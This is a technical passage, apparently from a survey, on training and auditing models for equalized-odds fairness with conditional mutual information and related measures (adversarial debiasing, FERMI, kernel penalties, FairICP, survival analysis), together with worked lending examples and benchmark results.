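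The direction of the error also depends on whether the auditor evaluates the discriminator on the same people used to fit it. For hard decisions, the most flexible discriminator is a table with one guess for each combination of decision and label. If the auditor fits and evaluates the table on the same people, the result is the plug-in estimate, which tends to be too high for a fair model. If the auditor evaluates it on new people, the expected estimate is at most the true CMI, provided that H(Z|Y) is known.

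### Adversarial debiasing

This training loop predates its interpretation in terms of CMI. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) call the discriminator an adversary. When the target is equalized odds, they give it the true label, so their method already conditions on Y. They prove that the predictor satisfies equalized odds if even the best discriminator has a cross-entropy no lower than H(Z|Y). This is the zero-CMI case of the theorem by Roh and colleagues, which also covers positive CMI. AIF360 includes the method, and *BiMi Sheets* lists that implementation for binary classification on tabular data.

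The main difference is in how the predictor learns. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss and h the gradient of the discriminator's loss, both with respect to the predictor's parameters. An ordinary penalty moves the predictor against g − αh, where α plays the part of λ. Zhang and colleagues move it against

g − proj_h(g) − αh,

where proj_h(g) is the component of g that lies along h. Removing this component prevents a step that improves predictions from also helping the discriminator. Suppose g = (2, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.25. The ordinary step is (−1.75, −1), which lowers both losses and so helps the discriminator. The projected step is (0.25, −1), which raises the discriminator's loss and still lowers the prediction loss, though by less.

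Under an ordinary penalty, training can settle at a compromise set by α, where g = αh. The projection removes this compromise because what remains of g is at right angles to h, so the two can't cancel. The updates then stop by themselves only where both gradients are zero, which is rare because a fair model is usually not the most accurate one. Zhang and colleagues made the steps smaller as training went on, which forces the model to settle. Roh and colleagues dropped the projection because it made training less stable in their experiments.

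On the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression as the predictor and built the discriminator to detect disparities at a cut-off of 0.5. It first passes the score through a curve whose steepness it learns:

s = σ( (1 + |c|) ln(u/(1 − u)) ),

where σ is the logistic function and c is a learned number. A large c turns the score almost into a hard decision. The discriminator then guesses the group from a weighted sum of s, sy and s(1 − y) plus a constant.

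This sum has no term for the label alone, so when s is close to zero the discriminator cannot use the label. The predictor can then raise the discriminator's loss by giving everyone low scores, without making its errors more equal. In the test data, this could raise the lowest achievable cross-entropy from H(Z|Y), about 0.611 nats, to H(Z), about 0.636. This loophole may be one reason the early models often came closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to local minima and largely overcame by increasing α during training. Adding y as a separate input would remove the loophole.

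The final model nearly satisfied equalized odds on 16,281 test records:

| | Women, before → after | Men, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (%) | 2.5 → 6.5 | 9.2 → 7.0 |
| True positive rate (%) | 55.1 → 55.4 | 63.3 → 56.5 |

Accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. Calculated from the published counts, the CMI of the hard decisions fell from 0.008 to about 0.00005 nats, which is no more than sampling noise would produce for a perfectly fair model. But the true positive rates became equal almost entirely because the model recognised fewer high-earning men. The original false positive rates have a ratio of 0.27 even though they differ by less than seven percentage points, which helps in interpreting the ratios that Roh and colleagues report for Adult.

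Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to get right and that poor settings quickly make it diverge. Their convergence result assumes that the discriminator's loss is convex in its own parameters and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge is untrue of most neural networks. When Kang and colleagues implemented the method for demographic parity, it predicted the same label for everyone on all three of their data sets. They had matched its settings to those of their own method, so more careful tuning might have avoided this.

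### Estimating the shortfall

Kang and colleagues try to correct the discriminator's error by estimating the part it misses. Their target is demographic parity, for which they write

I(U;Z) = H(Z) + E[ln q(Z|U)] + E[ln( P(Z|U) / q(Z|U) )].

The first two terms are the discriminator's estimate, and the last is the amount by which that estimate falls short of the true value. The formula is exact for any discriminator that gives every group a positive probability. If every term is conditioned on Y, the first two terms would add up to 0.003 nats for the second bank's weak discriminator, and the last term would be 0.014 nats.

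A third model estimates the last term. It is trained on pairs of an output and a group. Half of the pairs are real, and in the other half the group comes from the discriminator's guesses. Because the two kinds are equally common, the log-odds that a pair is real equal the logarithm in the last term.

Their third model is a logistic regression whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the output and the group. This form is too simple to correct the most important error, which occurs when the discriminator ignores U and always guesses the groups' overall shares. The real and artificial pairs then contain the same outputs and the same mix of groups, and differ only in which outputs go with which groups. A sum of separate terms cannot represent that difference, so the estimated correction is zero however strongly U depends on Z. A model that also included products of the output and the group could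 detect the difference.

In the experiments, the correction usually reduced disparities more than the discriminator alone did. On Adult, the complete method reduced the average gap in predictions between men and women from 0.066 to 0.047, while accuracy fell from 83.0 to 81.6 per cent. For groups formed from both sex and race, the gap fell only from 0.083 to 0.082.

Unlike adversarial debiasing, this method must be modified to target separation. Kang and colleagues outline a version for equal opportunity that trains the discriminator and the third model only on people with Y = 1, but they leave testing it to future work. Equalized odds would require either also training a discriminator and third model only on people with Y = 0, or giving both models the label as an extra input.

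### A chi-squared measure of dependence

The opponent can be much simpler if we replace mutual information with another measure that is also zero exactly under separation. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use the chi-squared divergence, which they call exponential Rényi mutual information. Their algorithm is named FERMI. For equalized odds, the measure is

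χ²(U;Z|Y) = Σ_y P(y) [ Σ_u Σ_z P(u,z|y)² / ( P(u|y) P(z|y) ) − 1 ].

Among the second bank's repayers, 40 per cent are approved members of group a, 10 per cent refused members of group a, 30 per cent approved members of group b and 20 per cent refused members of group b. The inner sum is

0.16/0.35 + 0.01/0.15 + 0.09/0.35 + 0.04/0.15 = 1.0476,

so repayers contribute 0.0476 before weighting. The same calculation gives 0.0196 for defaulters, and the average is 0.034. This is a plain number rather than a quantity in nats. It is about twice the CMI of 0.017, as we would expect from the earlier approximation for small gaps.

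The chi-squared measure is never smaller than the CMI. Let t be the ratio P(u,z|y) / (P(u|y)P(z|y)). The CMI is the average of ln t, the chi-squared measure is the average of t − 1, and ln t ≤ t − 1. A bank that reduces the chi-squared measure to 0.0006 therefore has a CMI of at most 0.0006 nats.

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the chi-squared value for label y is p0 p1 Δ² / (r(1 − r)). Since r(1 − r) is at most 1/4,

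Δ ≤ √( χ²(U;Z|Y) / (4 P(y) p0 p1) ).

For the second bank, the limit is 0.26, the same as the limit from the CMI. The measure still contains the factor p0 p1, so it also gives little weight to small groups. If approval rates for repayers stay at 0.8 and 0.6 but group b shrinks to 1 per cent of repayers, the repayers' contribution falls from 0.0476 to 0.0025.

### A matrix in place of a neural network

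Lowy and colleagues write the chi-squared measure as a maximum over a matrix W with a row for each group and a column for each possible decision. To condition on the label, we use a separate matrix for each value of Y. For label y, the measure equals

max over W of Σ_u Σ_z [ 2 w_zu P(u,z|y)/√P(z|y) − w_zu² P(u|y) ] − 1.

Each entry appears in its own quadratic expression, so we can maximise them separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

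w_zu = P(z|u,y) / √P(z|y),

and substituting this back gives the chi-squared formula. The entries are the best discriminator's guesses, each divided by the square root of the group's share. For repayers at the second bank, the entry for group a and approval is 0.571/√0.5 = 0.81. Eight numbers, four for each label, take the place of the discriminator network.

With an imperfect matrix, the value computed during training is still below the chi-squared measure, by Σ P(u|y)(w_zu − w*_zu)², where w* is the best matrix. It is therefore not guaranteed to exceed the CMI. The guarantee applies at the maximum, which the bank can calculate directly from the formula for w at any time.

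### Learning from one person at a time

FERMI replaces the frequencies P(u,z|y) and P(u|y) with averages of predicted probabilities. For a fixed W, the objective is then an average of one term per person. If f_u is the model's predicted probability of decision u for someone with label y and group z, the term is

Σ_u f_u [ 2 w_zu/√P(z|y) − Σ_z′ w_z′u² ] − 1,

where z′ runs over all groups. The group shares P(z|y) come from the full data set and do not depend on the model, so the bank computes them once. The average over a random batch then has the right expected value, whatever the size of the batch, and so does its gradient.

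The plug-in estimate of CMI lacks this property because it takes logarithms of averages. In a batch of one person, the group's average equals the overall average, so the estimate and its gradient are always zero. FERMI can still learn from that person because W stores information about the groups from earlier batches. With the best W for the second bank, raising the approval probability of a repayer in group b by 0.01 lowers that person's term by about 0.009, while the same change for a repayer in group a raises that person's term by about 0.010.

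The simpler loop that Roh and colleagues use has unbiased gradients because the cross-entropy of a fixed discriminator is an average over people. The projection is not such an average, so Lowy and colleagues are right about it when they say that earlier methods such as adversarial debiasing offer no straightforward way to obtain unbiased gradients. FERMI's more important advantage is that finding the best W is an easy problem with a single solution, whereas training a neural discriminator can get stuck.

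This makes a convergence proof possible. At each step, the algorithm changes the model to lower the objective and changes W to raise it. Lowy and colleagues prove that with any batch size, even one, the algorithm reaches a point where the expected size of the objective's gradient is at most ε. The number of gradient evaluations this takes is at most proportional to 1/ε⁵, so halving ε may take 32 times as much computation. If the batch size is proportional to 1/ε², the number of evaluations is at most proportional to 1/ε⁴.

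The proof requires the loss and the predicted probabilities to vary smoothly with the model's parameters, every group to occur in the data, and the average predicted probability of each class to stay above some positive number. For equalized odds, the last two conditions apply within each label. If the average probability of a class can approach zero, the algorithm still converges, but the bound worsens to 1/ε⁸. Rare groups and large penalty weights also slow convergence.

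The gradient can be small even when the model is unfair or its objective could be lower. The algorithm may have found a poor local solution, or λ may be too small. Another theorem shows that if the training set is large enough and the algorithm uses each record only once, it approaches a stationary point of the objective for the whole population, including new data.

### Experiments with FERMI

Lowy and colleagues tested equalized odds with logistic regression on the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute. They used the whole training set as one batch so they could include methods that do not work with smaller batches. None of the ten earlier approaches that act during training had a better trade-off between test error and the largest equalized-odds violation than their method. They published the comparison as curves, without a table of error rates.

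Their main test of small batches, on Adult with batch sizes from 1 to 64, used demographic parity instead. FERMI with a batch size of four did almost as well as with the full data set. At a batch size of one, none of the three competing methods did better than randomly replacing predictions with the more common label. FERMI also lost little when the researchers hid gender for 90 per cent of the training records, leaving about 3,000 with gender recorded. Because they chose those records at random, the rest still gave unbiased gradients.

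Two other experiments conditioned only partly on the label. In the first, a neural network classified online comments as toxic or not, and the aim was to equalise false positive rates between a Christian group and a combined Muslim and Jewish group. FERMI performed similarly to an earlier method, MinDiff, with batches of 128 and had the better trade-off with batches of 16. The second experiment used the Communities and Crime data, with three outcome classes and up to 18 binary protected attributes. FERMI had the lowest test error at each tested level of equal-opportunity violation. These results support using FERMI with small batches, but the theorem remains the main evidence that a batch of one is enough for equalized odds.

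Like soft counts, FERMI can miss disparities that appear once the bank applies a cut-off, because it uses only average predictions.

### Maximal correlation

Another family of penalties uses the maximal correlation, or Rényi correlation, which is the largest correlation that any function of the output can have with any function of the group. For equalized odds, we compute it within each label. Within a label, the chi-squared measure is a sum of squared correlations, the largest of which is the square of the maximal correlation. With two groups the sum has only one term, so the chi-squared value is the square of the maximal correlation. Lowy and colleagues omit the square when they state this relationship. Among the second bank's repayers, the chi-squared value is 0.048 and the maximal correlation is 0.22. With more groups, a penalty on the maximal correlation acts only on the strongest pattern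 of dependence, while the chi-squared penalty acts on all of them. The maximal correlation also takes more computation, since it requires a singular value of a matrix instead of a simple sum. Both measures can be large for some disparities that give a small mutual information. For the lender that refuses a group making up 1 per cent of repayers and approves every other repayer, both equal 1, while the mutual information is only 0.056 nats.

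### Comparing the opponents

| Opponent | Quantity it estimates | Error when the opponent is imperfect | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator (Roh and colleagues) | CMI of the score | Too low | Equals the CMI at the optimum; no proof of convergence |
| Discriminator with projection (Zhang and colleagues) | Whether the score adds information about Z | Too low | Equalized odds if an optimal discriminator gains nothing from the score |
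| Discriminator with correction (Kang and colleagues) | I(U;Z) | Either direction | The formula is exact, but the estimated correction may not be |
| Matrix (Lowy and colleagues) | Chi-squared measure for randomly drawn decisions | Too low | At least the CMI at the maximum; convergence to a stationary point for any batch size |

For a hard decision or a predicted probability with few groups and labels, the matrix is usually safer because the bank can calculate its best value exactly. A neural discriminator is more useful for a representation with hundreds of dimensions, which no small table can describe. The discriminator used in training is a poor test of such a representation because the predictor was trained to defeat it. The bank should freeze the representation, train several new discriminators of different forms on fresh data, and evaluate each on people it has not seen. The one with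 the lowest cross-entropy gives the highest estimate of the CMI. Choosing the best of several on the same people slightly overstates how well that discriminator performs, so the bank needs a final set of people to confirm the estimate.

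## Continuous outcomes and continuous protected attributes

Most of the methods so far assume that the label and the protected attribute each take only a few values. But a lender may want to predict an applicant's income, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects age, and both can take many values. The definition of CMI still works with integrals in place of sums. Zero CMI means that among people with the same income, predictions have the same distribution at every age. CMI is hard to estimate in this case because almost no two people in a sample have the same income.

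### Why counting fails

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants whose incomes all differ. If it treats each income as a separate label, every label class contains one person. As with a batch of one person, the plug-in estimate is then zero for every model, even one that explicitly lowers older applicants' scores.

The usual remedy is to divide each variable into bands, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The last column gives the approximate plug-in estimate for a perfectly fair model, calculated with the bias formula for hard counts.

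| Bands for each of U, Y and Z | Combinations | People per combination | Estimate for a fair model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 250 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 125 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | roughly 0.2 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 0.25 | formula no longer applies |

With ten bands, chance alone produces more than ten times the second bank's 0.017 nats. If the lender protects three attributes with ten bands each, there are 10,000 combinations of label and group, or five for every applicant, not counting the predictions.

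Wider bands contain more people but can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose a model overestimates everyone's income by £10,000. Its predictions depend only on income, so the CMI is zero. If the older people in the £20,000 to £40,000 band earn £35,000 and the younger ones earn £25,000, the model predicts £45,000 for the older people and £35,000 for the younger ones. These predictions fall in different bands, so they appear to depend on age once incomes are banded.

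Wide bands can also hide a real disparity. Among people who all earn £30,000, a model might predict £38,000 for older people and £22,000 for younger people. If both predictions fall in the same band, they are treated as equal.

CMI also has no upper limit when the attribute is continuous. Suppose a model predicts a person's exact income plus £10 for each year of age. Anyone who knows the income can work out the age from the prediction, so the CMI is infinite, even though a ten-year difference in age changes the prediction by only £100. If the predictions also contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £5,000, and age has a standard deviation of 12 years among people with the same income, the CMI is only about ½ ln(1 + (120/5,000)²) = 0.0003 nats.

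### Guessing the group with auxiliary classifiers

Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, allow continuous labels and predictions but require a categorical protected attribute. They use the fact that CMI is the average of ln[P(Z|U,Y)/P(Z|Y)], which involves only probabilities of group membership. An auditor can estimate it in three steps:

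1. Train a classifier to guess the group from the label, giving q(z|y).
2. Train another to guess the group from the label and the prediction, giving q(z|u,y).
3. Average ln[q(z|u,y)/q(z|y)] over all the people.

A companion paper, *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020), describes the result as how much better one can predict the group from the label and the model's prediction together than from the label alone.

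Training needs only the second classifier, which is a discriminator, but Steinberg and colleagues do not train it in alternation with the predictor. At every step they calculate its best weights directly by least squares:

W = (ΦᵀΦ + κI)⁻¹ ΦᵀA.

Each row of Φ contains chosen functions of one person's prediction and label, and A records each person's group. I is the identity matrix, and κ is a small number that keeps the weights stable. A smooth function then makes the guesses positive, and rescaling makes them add up to one. Gradients can pass through the whole calculation.

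The functions in Φ determine which disparities the penalty can detect. Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of incomes, and a model's errors are normal with mean zero in both, but with a standard deviation of £5,000 in group a and £10,000 in group b. The CMI is 0.093 nats, but a classifier that is linear in u and y detects no disparity, because neither group receives higher predictions on average. Adding u², uy and y² lets the classifier use the squared error, (u − y)², which is typically larger in group b.

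In their 2020 experiments, Steinberg and colleagues predicted violent crime in US communities, with majority-Black communities as the protected group, and law students' grades, with race as the protected attribute. On the crime data, the quadratic version had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and the linear version performed poorly. On the law-school data, the linear version was mostly adequate. In 100 simulated cases with known mutual information, the fast estimates were reasonable but less accurate than those of slower methods.

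The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of Z given Y, but an auditor has to estimate it. The expected estimate on new data is

CMI − (average error of q(z|u,y)) + (average error of q(z|y)),

where each error is the divergence of the true probabilities from the classifier's guesses. A weak classifier for the label and prediction together can hide a violation, just as a weak discriminator can in training. A weak classifier for the label alone can make a fair model look unfair.

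*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) tested how much the choice of classifier matters. It measured separation for 22 prediction models on each of three data sets, changed the classifier, and compared the resulting rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order.

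| Compared with logistic regression | Law school | Crime | Insurance costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Ridge and lasso are variants of linear classification, so their agreement with logistic regression may only mean that all three miss the same patterns. Rank correlations also do not show whether the models' scores were nearly tied. But an auditor who used a different classifier could have judged a different model fairest. In 40 synthetic data sets, Almajed and colleagues found more disagreement when the groups differed more, possibly because some classifiers then gave probabilities above 0.999.

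### Kernel measures

Kernel methods compare distributions without estimating their densities. A kernel k(v,v′) gives the similarity of two values, for example exp(−(v − v′)²/2). The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions P and Q is defined by

MMD²(P,Q) = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q).

With a suitable kernel, such as the one above, it is zero only when P and Q are the same.

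Lai and Guan (2025), in *FairICP*, train models to satisfy equalized odds for several protected attributes at once. To measure violations, Lai and Guan use the kernel partial correlation (KPC):

KPC = average MMD²(P(U|Y,Z), P(U|Y)) / average MMD²(δ_U, P(U|Y)).

Here δ_U puts all the probability on a person's actual prediction. The numerator measures how much learning Z changes the distribution of predictions for people with a given label. The denominator measures the change from learning the prediction itself. KPC is 0 exactly when separation holds and 1 when Y and Z together determine the prediction, so it is never infinite, but it still equals 1 for the model that adds £10 per year of age.

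The result also depends on the kernel. If U = αY + βZ + noise, where Y, Z and the noise are independent with variance 1, the linear kernel k(v,v′) = vv′ gives β²/(1 + β²), the squared partial correlation. For β = 0.5 this is 0.2. But a linear kernel compares only averages, so it misses the case where errors are twice as large in one group, which the exponential kernel detects.

The KPC estimator compares people with similar values instead of modeling Z given Y, so it requires data with enough similar people.

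CIRCE, short for conditional independence regression covariance, is a kernel penalty for training. Before training, a regression is fitted to predict kernel features of Z from Y. CIRCE then penalizes the covariance between the residuals of this regression and features of U and Y. The regression has to estimate the mean of the kernel features given Y correctly, but not the full density of Z given Y.

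A simplified version of the penalty, which uses age itself instead of kernel features, shows the effect of an error in the regression. Suppose income y is measured in standard deviations from its mean, and ages at income y average 40 + 5y with a standard deviation of ten years. If the regression estimates 40 + 4y, the residual still contains y, so the penalty is positive even for a perfect prediction of income. If a model lowers that perfect prediction by 0.01 for each year that a person is older than average for their income, its covariance with the residual is zero, so it avoids the penalty even though it treats people with the same income differently by age.

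### Dummy attributes

In 2020 Romano, Bates and Candès proposed giving everyone a dummy protected attribute that is fair by construction. As Lai and Guan describe it, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate Q(z|y), the distribution of the protected attribute at each label.
2. For each person, draw a dummy value Z̃ from Q at that person's label, without using the features or the prediction.
3. Train a discriminator to distinguish the real triples (U,Z,Y) from the dummy triples (U,Z̃,Y).
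4. Train the predictor to be accurate and to make the two kinds of triple hard to distinguish.

For example, a person with an income of £30,000 receives a random age typical of people with that income. The dummy age can be related to the prediction only through income. If Q is correct, the real and dummy triples have the same distribution exactly when the predictor satisfies separation, and the divergence of the real distribution from the dummy one equals the CMI.

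If Q is wrong, this divergence becomes

I(U;Z|Y) + average of D(P(Z|Y) ‖ Q(Z|Y)).

The added term does not depend on the predictor. The discriminator's loss corresponds to a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is not a sum of the two parts. A fair predictor still minimises this divergence, because under separation the discriminator can use only the differences between Z and Z̃ that it could detect without U. With an unlimited discriminator, the error therefore does not shift the target as it does with CIRCE, provided Q gives positive probability to every value that occurs.

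The error still distorts measurement and can hinder training. Suppose half the people at each income are over 40, but Q puts the share at 60 per cent. The added term is 0.020 nats, so a perfectly fair model appears to have a larger violation than the second bank's 0.017. A limited discriminator may also learn to detect the wrong ages instead of dependence on the prediction. Where Q gives zero probability to a value that occurs, the discriminator identifies the real triple without using the prediction, so the predictor receives no useful gradient.

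An auditor can also test for separation by generating 99 data sets with dummy attributes and computing a measure such as KPC on each. If only one dummy value is as large as the real one, the p-value is 2/100. This test is valid only if Q is correct, because an error in Q can make the test reject a fair model.

### Permuting several attributes at once

Estimating the distribution of Z given Y becomes much harder when Z combines age, sex and race. Lai and Guan avoid this by giving each person in the data someone else's complete set of attributes, which preserves the relationships between age, sex and race.

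A purely random permutation would break the link between attributes and labels, so the method favours permutations in which the attributes suit their new owners' labels. If person i receives the attributes of person π(i), the probability of the permutation should be proportional to the product of P(z_π(i) | y_i) over all people. By Bayes' rule,

P(z|y) = P(y|z) P(z) / P(y).

Every permutation uses the same attributes and labels, so the factors P(z) and P(y) cancel. The method can therefore use the product of P(y_i | z_π(i)), which requires only a model of the label given the attributes. Fitting that model is usually an ordinary regression or classification problem with one outcome.

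For example, suppose a 25-year-old earns £20,000 and a 55-year-old earns £40,000. Under the model, income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of £10,000 and a mean of £25,000 at age 25 and £35,000 at age 55. The odds of exchanging the two ages are e⁻², or 0.135, so the method exchanges them about 12 per cent of the time. If the two people had the same income, it would exchange them half the time. Training then uses a discriminator, as with dummy attributes.

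Lai and Guan prove that under separation, the real and permuted attributes have the same joint distribution with the labels and predictions. The proof assumes that P(y|z) is known. A permutation preserves the overall mix of attributes, but an error in P(y|z) gives the permuted attributes the wrong relationship with the labels, with the same consequences as an error in Q.

In simulations with 200 people and up to 10 relevant and 100 irrelevant attributes, FairICP's permutations were closer to the correct ones than those based on an estimate of P(z|y), especially with many attributes. The regression matched the linear relationship in the simulated data, which helped. With a more flexible density model, both methods did worse, but FairICP kept its advantage. In other simulations, FairICP came close to a version that used the true probabilities, while the dummy-attribute method fell behind as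 the number of attributes grew.

Lai and Guan also tested the methods on five tasks with real data, using neural networks and 100 random splits. The table gives prediction loss, then KPC. Loss is mean squared error for crime rates and the share of wrong predictions for the other tasks. The maximal-correlation method accepts only one attribute at a time, so they averaged its penalty over the attributes. The reduction method, by Agarwal and colleagues, handles only binary labels and categorical attributes.

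| Task and protected attributes | No constraint | FairICP | Dummy attributes | Maximal correlation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rate; population share of one race | 0.340 / 0.130 | 0.386 / 0.016 | 0.402 / 0.023 | 0.386 / 0.026 | – |
| Crime rate; population shares of three races | 0.340 / 0.259 | 0.418 / 0.054 | 0.621 / 0.058 | 0.596 / 0.068 | – |
| High income (ACS survey); sex, race, age | 0.210 / 0.073 | 0.215 / 0.025 | – | 0.220 / 0.021 | – |
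| High income (Adult); sex, race | 0.155 / 0.042 | 0.159 / 0.010 | 0.161 / 0.011 | 0.165 / 0.006 | 0.161 / 0.005 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS); sex, race | 0.336 / 0.046 | 0.402 / 0.008 | 0.417 / 0.008 | 0.443 / 0.008 | 0.400 / 0.002 |

FairICP's clearest advantage was on crime rates with three continuous attributes, where its loss was about a third lower than the alternatives' at a similar KPC. With categorical attributes there is little reason to prefer it. The reduction method had a slightly lower loss and a lower KPC on COMPAS, and on Adult its KPC was half of FairICP's at almost the same loss.

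On the ACS data, a permutation test still rejected separation for FairICP in 80 per cent of the splits. With about 40,000 people in each test set, even a small violation is easy to detect. The test also relies on an estimated P(y|z), so errors in that estimate may have caused some of the rejections.

### Predicting when an event will happen

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event, such as death, default or reoffending. Some people are censored, meaning observation ends before the event happens. Time is continuous, but decisions often depend on whether the event happens by a particular date, so Xie and Ge (2025), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis*, define equalized odds at a chosen set of time points. For each time t, the label Y_t is 1 if the data record the event by then and 0 otherwise. The decision U_t is 1 if the model predicts less than a 50 per cent chance of surviving past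 t. They require I(U_t;Z|Y_t) = 0 at every chosen t.

This makes the label binary again, and their protected attributes are categorical, so the method only has to count the groups within each label. What remains continuous is the model's risk score, s. Their method, conditional mutual information augmentation, adds normal noise ε to each score and averages

ln [ f(s + ε | y_t, z) / f(s + ε | y_t) ]

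over people and noise draws. To estimate each density f, it places a normal curve on the score of every person with the same label, or the same label and group, and averages the curves. With unlimited data, this gives the CMI of the noisy score. If that is zero, so is the CMI of the original score and therefore of the decisions. A positive value can understate the dependence, because noise removes information.

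The estimate depends heavily on the width of the normal curves. If they are too narrow, each person's own curve dominates and the estimate approaches its maximum, H(Z|Y_t), even for a fair model. If they are too wide, all the densities look alike and the estimate approaches zero.

Censoring creates a different problem, because someone who leaves the study after one year without reoffending is recorded as Y_t = 0 at two years, although nobody knows what happened in the second year. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who reoffend within two years and 100 who do not, and a model flags 80 per cent of the reoffenders and 20 per cent of the others. If 10 reoffenders in group a and 30 in group b leave the study before they reoffend, the recorded false positive rates are 25 and 34 per cent. The model then satisfies equalized odds for the true outcomes but not for the recorded ones.

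Xie and Ge address this indirectly. They assign any censored person an event time after observation ended, and choose these times together with the model's parameters during training to minimise the prediction loss and the fairness penalty. This makes fairness easier to achieve in training, but the assigned times need not be close to the real ones. The fairness penalty can also fall during training because the labels have changed rather than the predictions.

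They tested linear and neural models of two standard types, Cox and accelerated failure time, on data about deaths, loan repayment and reoffending. They used the reoffending data twice, once with ethnicity as the protected attribute and once with ethnicity and sex. In all 16 combinations, the method reduced the average gaps in both true and false positive rates compared with the same model without a fairness method. The average AUROC fell in 11 of them, by at most 7 per cent. With a neural Cox model and ethnicity as the protected attribute, the results on the reoffending data were:

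| | Average AUROC | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.730 | 0.028 | 0.076 |
| Xie and Ge | 0.691 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

An existing method that minimises the error of the worst-off subgroups sometimes did better. With a linear Cox model on the same data, it had an average AUROC of 0.743 and gaps of 0.005 and 0.009, compared with 0.723, 0.009 and 0.018 for the new method. But it was less reliable. With a neural Cox model on the data about deaths, its AUROC was only 0.550, and both gaps were larger than without any fairness method.

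Both parts of the new method seem necessary. Without the invented event times, the true positive gap on the loan data was 0.139 instead of 0.034. Without the CMI penalty, predictions on two data sets were no better than guessing. The loan results are uncertain because only about 100 loans were available for testing. Xie and Ge also report gaps without the underlying error rates, so it is unclear how far the gaps are small because the models give almost everyone the same decision.

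## How the methods compare on benchmark data and on new data

Researchers usually test a new fairness method on their own choice of data, network and settings, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Xu trained the count-based CMI penalty and several competing methods under nearly the same conditions. The penalty did best at ranking people while keeping the equalized-odds gap very small when decisions were drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, but it had no clear advantage when decisions were made with a cut-off.

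### Five data sets and one network

| Data set | Sample size | Label | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | High income | Gender |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Reoffends within two years | Race (Black or white) |
| Bank | 45,211 | Subscribes to a term deposit | Marital status, in two groups |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Smiling | Gender |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | 2,576 | Occupation, 20 classes | Race, 9 groups |

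The competing methods were adversarial training, FR-Train, dummy attributes, FairDRO, the reduction method and a version of InfoFair. All the neural methods used the same two-hidden-layer network, optimiser and number of passes through the data. For CelebA, the network received 512 numbers that a fixed image model had computed from each photograph. Xu split each data set into five folds, used each fold in turn as test data, and repeated this for a range of penalty weights.

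Some of the competing methods differ from their published forms. The adversary receives the network's internal representation but not the label, so it pushes the representation towards demographic parity. FR-Train's discriminator also receives the label, which makes it the closer comparison for separation. Xu also modified InfoFair, which originally targeted demographic parity, to use an estimate of dependence within each label.

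Only the CMI penalty and InfoFair had their gradients balanced against those of the prediction loss. Balancing greatly improved the CMI penalty's results on the occupation data, so it may explain some of the penalty's advantage over the other methods.

### Steep and gentle frontiers

On Bank, utility falls steeply as CMI approaches zero, and it also falls as the equalized-odds gap shrinks. For randomly drawn decisions, raising the CMI penalty's mixing weight from 0.1 to 0.8 reduced the gap from 0.017 to 0.007, but also reduced accuracy from 0.865 to 0.830 and AUROC from 0.914 to 0.880.

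The tradeoff between fairness and predictive performance is less steep on Adult. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the gap from 0.049 to 0.008 but AUROC only from 0.798 to 0.793. Accuracy fell more, from 0.713 to 0.680, because the penalty moved the predicted probabilities closer together. The tradeoff is not steep on COMPAS either.

No method had the best curve in every plot of utility against CMI. On Adult, FairDRO was slightly ahead for randomly drawn decisions, and the CMI penalty was slightly ahead for hard ones. On COMPAS, FairDRO and the CMI penalty shared the lead for randomly drawn decisions, while InfoFair was slightly ahead for hard ones. The CMI penalty's main advantage was that raising its weight moved the model fairly steadily towards separation. On Bank, FairDRO's curve doubled back on itself, and InfoFair lost most of its utility at some weights.

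### Randomly drawn decisions

The appendix tables give each method's best accuracy and best AUROC within a given limit on the gap. These results are for randomly drawn decisions with a gap of at most 0.01, with accuracy first and AUROC second. A dash means the tables list no qualifying model.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Bank | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI penalty | 0.680 / 0.793 | 0.546 / 0.697 | 0.830 / 0.880 | 0.545 / 0.894 |
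| Dummy attributes | 0.682 / 0.736 | 0.529 / 0.688 | 0.864 / 0.623 | – |
| Adversarial training | 0.725 / 0.599 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.881 / 0.518 | – |
| FR-Train | 0.547 / 0.511 | – | 0.717 / 0.507 | – |
| InfoFair | – | – | – | 0.504 / 0.500 |

The CMI penalty had the highest AUROC on all four data sets, which is the best support for Xu's conclusion that the penalty often improves results when fairness violations are low. It was also more stable. On Adult, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.003 across the folds, compared with 0.28 for FR-Train.

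Adversarial training is more accurate on Adult and Bank, but mostly because few people in either data set have a positive label. Its accuracy on Adult is 0.725. A model that gave everyone a 6.5 per cent chance of a high income would have the same accuracy and no gap, but it could not rank anyone. On Bank, its accuracy of 0.881 is slightly worse than predicting "no" for everyone, because about 88 per cent of customers did not subscribe.

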